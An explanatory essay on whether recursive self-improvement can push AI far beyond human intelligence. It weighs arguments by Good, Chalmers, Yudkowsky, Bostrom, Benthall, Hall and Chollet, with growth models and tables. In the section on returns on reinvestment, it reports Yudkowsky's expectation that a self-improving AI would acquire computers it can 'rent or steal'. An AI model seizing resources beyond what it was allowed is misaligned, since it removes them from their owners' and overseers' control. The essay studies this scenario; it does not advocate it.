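# Can Recursive Self-Improvement Reach Arbitrarily High Intelligence? Cognitive Power, Wisdom and Results

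## What the question asks and what "intelligence" means in it

In recursive self-improvement, improvements to an artificial intelligence (AI) system make it, or its successor, better at making further improvements. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on it.

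Whether recursive self-improvement can reach arbitrarily high intelligence is harder to answer than it looks, partly because people conflate three claims: that an AI system can improve itself, that it can keep doing so without limit, and that a more intelligent system will achieve more in the world. A program that makes itself ten per cent faster once and then finds nothing else to change has improved itself, but this supports neither of the other claims.

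### What "arbitrarily high" can mean

On one reading, intelligence has no ceiling, and for any level, some system in the chain of improvements will eventually pass it, though this may take a very long time.

A weaker reading allows a ceiling but places it far above human level. Most advocates defend something like this. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out endless improvement, but thinks it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limit. The end point he argues for is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which he calls AI++ or superintelligence. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe an intelligence explosion as a fairly rapid passage from human-level AI to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". Critics address a similar claim.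 The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the hypothesis, takes it to predict artificial agents "orders of magnitude more intelligent than their human creators" (Thorstad, 2024). None of these claims requires unlimited intelligence, so to refute them a critic would have to show that the ceiling is low, not just that one exists.

The most demanding reading adds a deadline: there is some finite date by which the process has passed every finite level. (Mathematicians would call this singular growth, and it is more than merely faster than exponential.) Chalmers gives an example. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own working time to build another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and suppose every later machine can do the same. The first step takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole infinite series adds up to

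$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years.}$$

Intelligence multiplies by 1.1 at every step, so it exceeds any given number within four years. If the machines got more intelligent but no faster, each step would still take two years, and a thousandfold gain, which needs 73 steps, would take 146 years. Intelligence would still have no ceiling, but there would be no date by which it had passed every level. Physics is an obstacle to the faster version, because the machine that builds the 73rd successor would have to run nearly five billion trillion times as fast as the first.

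Intelligence could improve forever without passing a fixed limit. Chalmers raises the possibility that a 10% gain in one generation yields only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that sequence would be better than the one before it, but none would be more than about 21% above the starting point.

### What counts as self-improvement

The most literal case is a program that rewrites itself, and it matters which part changes. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts current systems by the layer they modify. Some revise only the prompt, the text from which a language model works. Others build up a store of memories or reusable skills. A few alter the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and a few rewrite the scaffolding, the ordinary software that calls the model and connects it to tools. A system that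 rewrites its scaffolding may do better at its tasks while the model itself stays unchanged.

Good instead meant a machine that designs a successor. The designer needn't change or understand its own workings, as long as it has enough engineering skill to build something better. The "self" that improves is then a succession of machines, and much depends on the generation time, which is how long each machine takes to produce the next.

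The loosest case is a laboratory whose AI does part of the research. The AI might write code or run experiments while people decide what to try, and the resulting better model speeds up the next round. The self-improving system here is the organisation, with its staff, chips and budget. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, includes all three cases. In his view, an AI reinvests its cognitive abilities to get more of them whether it rewrites its code, writes a successor, builds a better chip factory or earns money to rent more servers.

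How much it means to call a system self-improving depends on where one draws its boundary. Self-improvement is a strong claim about an isolated program, and few qualify, but it is nearly trivial for a whole economy, because people have long used computers to design better computers. Yudkowsky describes a scenario of the wider kind, "intelligence combustion", and attributes the rough view behind it to the economist Robin Hanson. In this scenario, no single AI ever contributes more than a small fraction of progress in computer science, and growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the world's mental work. Yudkowsky himself thinks machines would break with this pattern, because humans have applied the gains from agriculture, science and computing to nearly everything except their own brains, which they could neither enlarge nor speed up, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve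 itself.

Getting better at tasks is also different from getting better at improving. Zhang and colleagues adopt a scheme from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whose lowest level is code that changes itself to no benefit, as some computer viruses do. The next level is weak self-improvement, where a system tunes its performance within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement raises the system's capacity to improve. They judge from the evidence that almost all current systems are of the weak kind and that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong one.

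One can also define self-improvement so that the answer must be no, which Yudkowsky warns against. He discusses a proposal by Matt Mahoney to count a system as self-improving only if, in isolation, it raises its own Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it. This quantity provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But the proof is relevant to a real intelligence explosion only if a machine has to raise its Kolmogorov complexity in isolation before it can invent powerful technology, which Yudkowsky thinks is plainly false. His objection seems right, but it leaves open whether some better-chosen limit applies.

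### Three meanings of "intelligence"

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. In 1986, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts for a definition, and each gave a different one, according to Gignac and Szodorai's *Defining intelligence* (2024). Three kinds of definition matter most here.

The psychometric approach starts from tests. In 1905 Alfred Binet built the first modern one out of 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body, and it predicted how well children did at school. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a statistical factor called the general factor, or g, reflects this tendency. Most researchers in the field take g seriously, though the statistician Cosma Shalizi has argued that it is an artefact of the method. A modern IQ score gives a person's standing relative to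 other people, on a bell curve centred at 100. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that a relative score does not work for machines, because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines keeps changing. An IQ of a million would not describe anything, so intelligence that rises without limit has to be measured on an absolute scale.

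Legg and Hutter instead define intelligence by the achievement of goals. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) reduces 70-odd definitions by psychologists, AI researchers and dictionaries to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also turned this into a formula, which matters for the question of ceilings. Yudkowsky uses a similar definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization": the power to steer events towards preferred outcomes in many different fields without using much computation. The chess computer Deep Blue could do this only in chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

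In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. His definition, as Gignac and Szodorai quote it, takes into account what the system knows at the start, how much experience it gets and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Skill that engineers built in, or that took enormous practice to acquire, counts for little. Gignac and Szodorai similarly object that Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require the goals to be new to the agent. Without that requirement, they argue, one ends up measuring achievement or expertise.

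The same system can rank very differently on these measures. Suppose a program has ready-made routines for several hundred jobs, including the pattern puzzles of a standard intelligence test, but needs a million worked examples to learn anything new. It beats every human on the puzzles. It ranks somewhere in the middle on goals achieved across many environments, because it does well wherever a routine fits and fails everywhere else. As a learner, it ranks below a child who picks up a card game in ten minutes. Adding another hundred routines would help it achieve more goals but wouldn't make it better at learning. Whether they would help it build a successor depends on what the routines are for.

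Chalmers shows that the argument for an explosion can be made without the word "intelligence". It requires some capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that an increase in it brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. He suggests programming ability. The argument also requires that this capacity correlate with whatever we care about, whether that is doing science, making weapons or being happy. Otherwise, programming ability could explode without affecting the rest. He regards whether each correlation holds as a substantive question, and adds that correlations found in humans may not hold in artificial systems.

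### Cognitive power, practical wisdom and intellect

Chalmers says that intelligence might correlate rather poorly with wisdom, depending on how one measures intelligence. Here, cognitive power means speed and skill at solving problems already posed. Practical wisdom means good judgement about which problems and goals deserve effort, how far to trust one's own reasoning, and when to change course.

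Binet, the founder of intelligence testing, put judgement at the centre of intelligence and also called it "good sense" and "practical sense". Later testers mostly defined intelligence more narrowly. The psychologist Cyril Burt, for example, wanted to measure an intellectual quality apart from the effects of a child's zeal and interest. People's best performance also differs from what they usually do. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much intellectual activity people typically engage in.

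"Intellect" is ambiguous too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it to mean any mind when he defines superintelligence as "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans". The historian Richard Hofstadter used it for the critical and reflective side of mind, which a very capable problem-solver might lack.

Writers on the singularity have no settled usage for these terms. "Singularity" can mean technological change so rapid that nobody can predict the consequences, Good's intelligence explosion, or the strict mathematical case in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers distinguishes all three and adopts Good's. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) after hearing Chalmers speak, complained that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ (his term for AI beyond the most intelligent human) or AI++.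 The complaint is partly fair. The published paper defines each term by comparison with human beings, but the comparison assumes a measure of intelligence that the paper leaves unspecified. Yudkowsky leaves "intelligence" loosely defined, arguing that people could ask why fire is hot long before anyone could say what fire was. A loose definition is enough for posing the question, but it helps less in deciding whether a higher score on some measure reflects an increase in the kind of intelligence that drives recursive self-improvement.

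Advocates of an intelligence explosion, including Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky, hold that self-improvement could take machines far beyond human intelligence, and that no known obstacle lies close to our level. Their opponents reply that no mind gets far by working on itself alone, because problem-solving ability depends on tools, experiments and other people, and improves only as fast as they allow. Other critics accept that machines could have great cognitive power but deny that wisdom comes with it. The disagreement depends on whether intelligence has a ceiling and how high it is, what the equations of growth imply, and whether research yields less as a field advances. It also depends on whether a system can judge its own improvements without an external signal, such as a proof checker or an experiment, and on how well test scores predict what people and machines later achieve.

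## The case that self-improvement goes far beyond human intelligence

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is only a few sentences long. Chalmers spells out the steps, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which one fails. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+, as before, is AI beyond the most intelligent human, and AI++ is superintelligence. The argument then runs:

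1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a more cautious timeline than many advocates have given. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or unwillingness. The term doesn't cover everything that could prevent an intelligence explosion, because if it did, the conclusion would be close to trivial.

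### Premise by premise

Chalmers has two main arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and if people learn to emulate it closely enough, the emulation will behave roughly as a person does. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. He judges intelligence purely by behaviour here, so someone who thinks no machine could be conscious can still accept the premise.

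The second premise depends on whether the method that produces AI is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because, as Chalmers points out, getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks more promising. If a learning algorithm reaches human level, engineers can probably improve the algorithm or extend the training. An opponent would have to hold that human intelligence happens to be at a limit, either on how intelligent anything can be or on how intelligent a system we can build. Chalmers finds neither view very plausible, but he doesn't claim to have ruled them out.

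The third premise is Good's argument, which Chalmers turns into a mathematical induction. Let $G(x)$ be the amount of some capacity that system $x$ has, and let $G'(x)$ be the most of that capacity that $x$ can build into another system. The induction needs two assumptions. People can build something better than themselves, so $G'$ exceeds $G$ in our own case. And if one system in the chain has 10% more of the capacity than another, then the best system it can build is at least 10% better than the best the other can build. Chalmers calls this second assumption a proportionality thesis. Let AI$_0$ stand for us, AI$_1$ for the best machine we can build, and $\delta$ for the ratio between them. AI$_1$ can then build a machine at least $\delta$ times better than itself, that machine can do the same, and after $n$ generations

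$$G(\text{AI}_n) \ge \delta^n \, G(\text{AI}_0).$$

If each generation is 10% better than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The proportionality thesis only has to hold for that long, and only for one type of machine. This makes the argument much harder to refute than if it needed a law that covered every possible mind.

The self-amplifying capacity also has to correlate with the capacities that people care about. Chalmers needs only a weak correlation, which he calls loose tracking. For any level of the capacity we care about, some level of the self-amplifying capacity must be high enough to guarantee it. Suppose programming ability has to rise a thousandfold before scientific ability rises a hundredfold. The hundredfold rise then takes 73 generations instead of 49, but it still happens. He weakens the condition further by letting the self-amplifying capacity correlate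 with the capacities of the systems a machine can build, rather than with the machine's own. Skill at design may not make a machine happy, for example, but it might enable the machine to create happy systems. A capacity that levels off however good the machine gets at programming would fail the original condition and might fail the weaker one too. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities meet the condition for an explosion to be interesting.

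Whether the proportionality thesis holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If a series of machines scores 1.1, 1.21, 1.331 and so on, each gain is 10%. On a scale that uses the logarithm of the same scores, each gain is a fixed amount, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total. So for nearly any measure on which the thesis holds, there is another on which it fails. This problem also arises in practice. Yudkowsky notes that exponentially more computing power gives a fixed chess program only a linear rise in its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Chalmers responds by admitting only measures that roughly match our intuitive sense of intelligence. That may be enough for comparing a mouse with a person, but it is less helpful for deciding whether one superhuman machine is 10% or 2% better than another, and the argument depends on differences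 of that size.

### What happens if the gains shrink

Chalmers accepts that the proportionality thesis is the most promising target for opponents, because the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. The table below compares three cases, each starting at 1: constant gains of 10%, gains of 10% divided by the generation number, and Chalmers's example, in which the gains halve each generation.

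| Gain in each generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.61 | 2.59 | 117 | 13,781 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, 2%… | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625%… | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

When the gains halve each generation, almost nothing is left to gain after five generations. Yet that chain is just as recursive as the one whose gains stay at 10%, so we can't infer how far a process goes from recursion alone. That depends on how quickly the gains shrink, if they shrink at all.

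In the intermediate case, returns diminish but the chain eventually passes any level of intelligence. It needs about 620 generations to double and roughly 60 billion billion to reach a hundred times its starting level. Even at one generation per second, that would take more than a hundred times the age of the universe. If the gains shrink more slowly, as 10% divided by the square root of the generation's number, the chain reaches a hundred times its starting level in about 570 generations.

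Chalmers gives three reasons for thinking the gains won't shrink like this, at least not soon. First, a 10% improvement in intellectual ability might produce breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. Second, small differences between people already seem to make large differences to what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Third, even if intelligence stalls, a modest increase combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects. The comparison with Turing is weaker than it looks, because the proportionality thesis is about whether a better designer can produce a much better designer, which Turing never did. His example suggests only that a better designer produces much better machines.

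He also considers whether a chain of small improvements might get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve. He thinks this is less likely because a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, which leaves many routes to improvement, and because a designer can also skip directly to a promising design that is quite different from the current one. He admits that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or another resource, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivational. People may decide not to build such machines, or the machines may decline to build successors, perhaps because they realise that doing so isn't in their interests.

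Taken literally, the induction shows that intelligence has no ceiling. Chalmers accepts that physics imposes limits, so he defends only the weaker reading, in which any ceiling lies far above human intelligence, and he keeps to it in his 2012 reply to critics. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad takes the singularity hypothesis to include accelerated growth that leads to a discontinuity in human history, which is a stronger claim than line 4 of Chalmers's argument.

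### Returns on reinvestment

Chalmers makes the proportionality thesis look plausible but offers little evidence for it. Yudkowsky looks for evidence by asking what return an AI would get if it kept reinvesting its cognitive work in improving its own cognition.

Yudkowsky explains why the size of the return matters so much by describing the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reactor's behavior depended on $k$, the average number of further neutrons each neutron produced. While $k$ was below 1, the neutron level rose a little each time the team pulled out a control rod, then leveled off. When $k$ reached 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky uses the example only to show that a small change in the return can separate a process that dies out from one that keeps growing.

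If the return is low, he calls the result an intelligence fizzle. Suppose most problems get exponentially harder, so that $w$ units of work improve the system by only $\log(w)$. A million units of work then improve it by about 13.8 units (using natural logarithms). When the system adds those 13.8 units to its original million and tries again, the second improvement is only about 0.000014 units larger than the first. This increase gets even smaller with each further round.

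The time each round takes also matters. An investment that grows by 0.1% an hour, with the proceeds reinvested every hour, grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns a hundredfold at the end of the year. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI to start with its own code and with computers it can rent or steal, and to leave chip factories until later. He concedes that changes to the code will eventually reach a limit, but he thinks the system will by then be capable enough to invent new technology, including much faster hardware.

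Good assumed that self-improvement would begin with a machine that surpasses every human at everything, but Yudkowsky thinks it could begin with far less. Natural selection produced human beings without any understanding, though by one estimate it had to search through between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ organisms to do it. An AI that was cleverer than natural selection but worse than a human computer scientist might therefore be able to start improving itself. But a system may have to be good enough to do real computer science before it can contribute much, just as a mouse would probably do no better than chance at redesigning mice. Writing in 2013, Yudkowsky guessed that the starting point was somewhere between an improved version of the optimisation software of the time and a very fast machine with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann.

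### What the evolution of the brain suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. The step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took roughly 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to us took another 1.8 million. If each step up in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer. Human brains are also only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference in ability to better "algorithms", meaning the way the brain processes information.

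The growth of hominid brains is also evidence that extra thinking was valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms so that it can do the same work on 19%. If additional thinking had little value, natural selection should have shrunk the brain to save energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so additional thinking must have been worth the energy, and better algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

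An obvious objection is that selection on the brain may have intensified once early humans were competing mainly through cleverness, which could hide how much harder each improvement was to find. Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction $s$ has a probability of about $2s$ of spreading through a population of size $N$, and if it does spread, it takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 770 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 7,700 generations. If the benefit of each new mutation had dropped sharply, evolution would therefore have become very slow, however strongly it favoured intelligence. He concedes that sexual selection may have given large reproductive rewards for small cognitive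 differences, and that an AI working on a scientific problem would get no such bonus.

This is decent evidence that there was no barrier between ape and human intelligence, but it doesn't show what comes after. Yudkowsky's extrapolation assumes that improving a mind doesn't suddenly get harder just past the human level. He says there is no known reason why it should, and that it would be a strange coincidence if it did. But the fossil record can't be used to check this, because it contains no minds beyond that level. There is even a hint of levelling off in the record: Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong pressure for larger brains in recent evolutionary history. Natural selection also tested every change on living animals, whereas an AI that rewrites itself needs another way to tell which changes are improvements.

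The gap between humans and chimpanzees raises a further problem. Humans have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, which might suggest that a modest improvement in brain design brings enormous rewards. But there are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can talk and write. No single human brain could have discovered and harnessed electricity from scratch. If most of our advantage comes from crossing a threshold that let us accumulate knowledge, then it was a one-time gain, and a machine that is already across the threshold can't collect it again. (Chollet takes a related idea much further, as the next section explains.)

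Yudkowsky constructs a version of this objection himself, in which going from no sharing of knowledge to 1% might bring greater benefits than going from 1% to 99%. He replies that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that there is no particular reason for the supply of such gains to stop at humans. Humans still can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another or edit the way their own brains work, and a machine might do both. That is a good reason to think some thresholds remain, but it doesn't establish whether they are worth as much as language was. Yudkowsky concedes that claims about one-time gains are hard to confirm or falsify from the historical record.

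If the returns are as high as Yudkowsky thinks, the final step is to let the system being improved do the improving. Evolution improved brains from outside and didn't get better at designing them as they improved, whereas an AI's improvements would make its next improvements come faster. He therefore expects most systems either to stall without outside help or to take off, with few in between. He is confident about the direction of growth but says he lacks the data for numerical predictions. Like Chalmers, he allows for a ceiling far above human level. Speed might rise towards infinity in a simple model, but he expects very high physical limits to stop this growth. His argument requires only that a machine gain a huge advantage over people in solving problems.

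### How hard the system is to improve

Bostrom made a similar argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), using a ratio. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, states it as

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent with that effort. Human researchers supply the effort at first, but the system can supply more and more of it as it improves. How quickly the ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance grows determines whether the move from human level to superintelligence takes decades or longer (a slow takeoff), months or years (a moderate one), or minutes to days (a fast one).

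Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turns this into an equation that one can solve. Let $I$ be the system's intelligence. Its own contribution to the effort is $\alpha I$, the researchers contribute a constant $\beta$, and recalcitrance is a constant $k$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha I + \beta}{k}.$$

The more intelligent the system is, the faster it improves, so intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise with intelligence as well, which it might do if the system makes the easy discoveries first and has to search longer for each of the others:

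$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}.$$

As $I$ gets large, the right-hand side approaches the constant $\alpha_o/\alpha_r$. The system keeps putting in more effort, but the work gets harder at the same rate, so growth becomes linear. A system that starts at 1 and doubles every year passes 1,000 within ten years, while one that gains one unit a year takes 999 years to reach 1,000.

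Linear growth rules out an explosion but not arbitrarily high intelligence, since a quantity that rises by one unit a year eventually passes every level. There is a ceiling only if recalcitrance becomes infinite at some finite level of intelligence. Benthall argues that this happens to a system that can change only its own software, using prediction as his example because nearly every other goal depends on it. He models the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with prior probabilities for various hypotheses and updates them as data come in. There are four ways it could predict better. It can calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are exact. It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently improve its prior, because the prior is by definition what it believes before learning anything from the data. The fourth way is to get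 better data, which has no fixed bound but requires interacting with the world.

Such a system therefore has a ceiling if its hardware and data are fixed. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us how high the ceiling is. Most real systems only approximate the ideal calculation, and a better approximation can improve their performance a lot. Yudkowsky compares two chess programs: Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on a machine that performed 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on about a fifth of that computing power. Benthall's argument counts against unlimited intelligence, but not against the claim, defended by Bostrom, Chalmers and Yudkowsky, that machines could end up greatly exceeding us.

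Benthall says his argument isn't decisive. He and Yudkowsky agree that a system can't keep improving forever by editing its own code, but they disagree about what happens when it seeks more hardware and data from outside. Yudkowsky expects it to get hardware cheaply because so many computers already exist and can be rented. Benthall points out that the cost of hardware and data depends on the system's surroundings as well as its intelligence. If each new source is harder to find than the last, recalcitrance rises again and prevents the explosion.

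## The case that no mind improves far by working on itself alone

Benthall concludes that a self-improving system has to get better hardware and data from its surroundings. Other critics argue that people have become better at solving problems because their tools, knowledge and institutions improved, while their brains stayed much the same. If the same is true of AI, a system that worked only on its own mind wouldn't get far.

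Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, an essay on whether future AIs will be smarter than people or just faster, argues that the idea of runaway self-improvement confuses IQ, which is fairly stable over a person's life, with the knowledge and sophistication of the scientific community, which keeps growing. The average IQ of scientists may have fallen since Galileo's day because there are now so many more of them, yet science can do far more. The essay infers that a self-improving AI would improve as science does, and would look much like the scientific community run at a higher speed. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with technology and other aids.

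The essay is unsigned, but the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall very probably wrote it. Its author mentions an earlier paper that examined evolution and science as models of unlimited learning, and *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) examines both. The essay also uses the unusual word "hyperhuman", which Hall uses in *Kinds of Minds* for something like superintelligence.

Hall's paper explains why a community might keep improving where a single mind stalls. For fifty years, researchers had built programs that were supposed to keep learning, and all of them had stalled. The best known were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which seemed to work well at first and then stopped finding anything new. Many in the field concluded that unlimited self-improvement was impossible and called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall replies that evolution faced the same problem of searching an ever larger space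 of possibilities, and should have stopped at single cells unless something kept the search manageable. Science hasn't stopped either. Better instruments and communication make the next discovery easier, and one scientist's innovation improves the work of many others, much as a useful mutation spreads through a population.

Every learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some kinds of explanation over others, to generalise from limited data. Individuals often get this bias wrong, and a learner with the wrong bias may never find the right explanation, however long it works. A community can try many biases until one fits, an advantage that a longer life or a better memory wouldn't give an individual. Hall's example is Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. This is a better reason to doubt that a mind can improve far alone than the fact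 that scientists use tools.

### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

The Foresight essay leaves one important role for individual intelligence, since a mind may need some minimum amount of it to take part in the process at all. The essay takes this idea from lectures the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that he wanted to account for a difference between organisms and machines. Organisms reproduce and seem to become more complex without limit as they evolve. A factory, by contrast, is more complicated than its products, and it seems to have to be, because a machine that builds another must contain both a description of it and the means to carry out the description. A chain of machines that build machines should therefore get simpler at every step.

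Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that size, they can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, and the process "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of elementary parts, and admitted that nobody yet had a proper definition of complexity.

Hall looks for a similar threshold on the IQ scale. He suggests that the average person may fall just short of it, since a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140. He speculates that a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. But von Neumann's threshold can't support this, because his notion of complexity concerns what a machine can construct. A bacterium already passes by that standard, though it can't design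 anything. Von Neumann's argument also concerns single machines that each build a better one, which is closer to Good's chain of ultraintelligent machines than to a scientific community.

### Chollet's objections and Yudkowsky's replies

Two years before he proposed his definition of intelligence, Chollet published an essay against the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky answered it claim by claim in December of the same year, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

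Chollet denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that this average includes worlds with no patterns in them, and we don't live in one. He illustrates degrees of generality with coin flips. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 works for only one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no opinion about the coin, and after $M$ heads and $N$ tails it gives heads a probability of

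$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}.$$

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at about two thirds. Within a few hundred flips, it does almost as well as the fixed rule on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, and it can also learn that a coin lands heads only 7% of the time. If the sequence is heads, tails, tails, repeating, Laplace's rule settles on one third for heads and never does better, while a person soon predicts every flip. So Yudkowsky is right that one method can be more general than another even though none is good at everything. An intelligence explosion needs machines that are more general than people, but they don't have to be perfectly general.

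A related claim is that human intelligence specialises in being human and depends on a human upbringing. Chollet doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its arms, and notes that children who grow up in the wild can't acquire language later. Yudkowsky answers that human children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to build a brain that could manage without them. The failure of children raised in the wild therefore doesn't show how much of our intelligence comes from our surroundings, or that a designed system would need as much from its own. A mind needs some experience, but it may not need much. Human Go players learn from past games and stronger opponents, but the program AlphaGo Zero used neither and reached a far superhuman level in three days by playing against itself.

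AlphaGo Zero does show that an isolated system can surpass a whole culture's knowledge of a subject. But in Go the rules are fixed, a practice game takes very little time and computation, and every game ends with a clear result. Someone who redesigns a mind has no equally easy way to find out whether the new design is better.

Chollet also argues that if the brain determined problem-solving ability, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and would take over the world, which they don't. (A later section covers how much IQ predicts.) Yudkowsky responds that human brains differ too little to show what a much better mind could do. Nobody has ever had a brain a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster, and Einstein could not have had a whole new mental faculty. Suppose such a faculty needed ten genetic parts, each carried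 by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the parts strongly, so complex abilities tend to be either universal in a species or absent. Similarly, the cleverest chimpanzee's inability to build a rocket was no evidence about whether humans could. Yudkowsky's reply refutes Chollet's inference, but it isn't evidence that a machine with a larger or faster brain would achieve proportionately more.

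Their disagreement about bottlenecks matters more for recursive self-improvement. Chollet writes that our brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process", since the ability to design AI lies mostly in external, collective tools. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with computers but without new physics or biology experiments, progress might speed up fiftyfold. He guesses that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed it up at most fivefold.

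These numbers are only guesses, but they show that the dispute depends on how much research time goes to things other than thinking. If thinking gets a thousand times faster and nothing else does, progress can speed up fiftyfold only if everything else took up at most about 2% of the original working time. If waiting for experiments took up 20%, the gain is limited to about fivefold. Yudkowsky expects fast thinkers to get around part of this limit by choosing smaller experiments. Neither he nor Chollet measures how research time divides up, so the argument doesn't settle how large the gain would be, though it does make it hard to believe that faster brains would make no difference.

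Chollet's central claim is that civilisation as a whole, not any individual, will create superhuman AI. He concludes that such an AI would be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky points out that this requires a premise like "no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has", which Deep Blue disproved in chess. He adds that Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers that human minds combine badly because speech carries so little information between them. However, Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero overtook civilisation only at playing a game. Neither designed its successor, and teams of people did the research that produced them.

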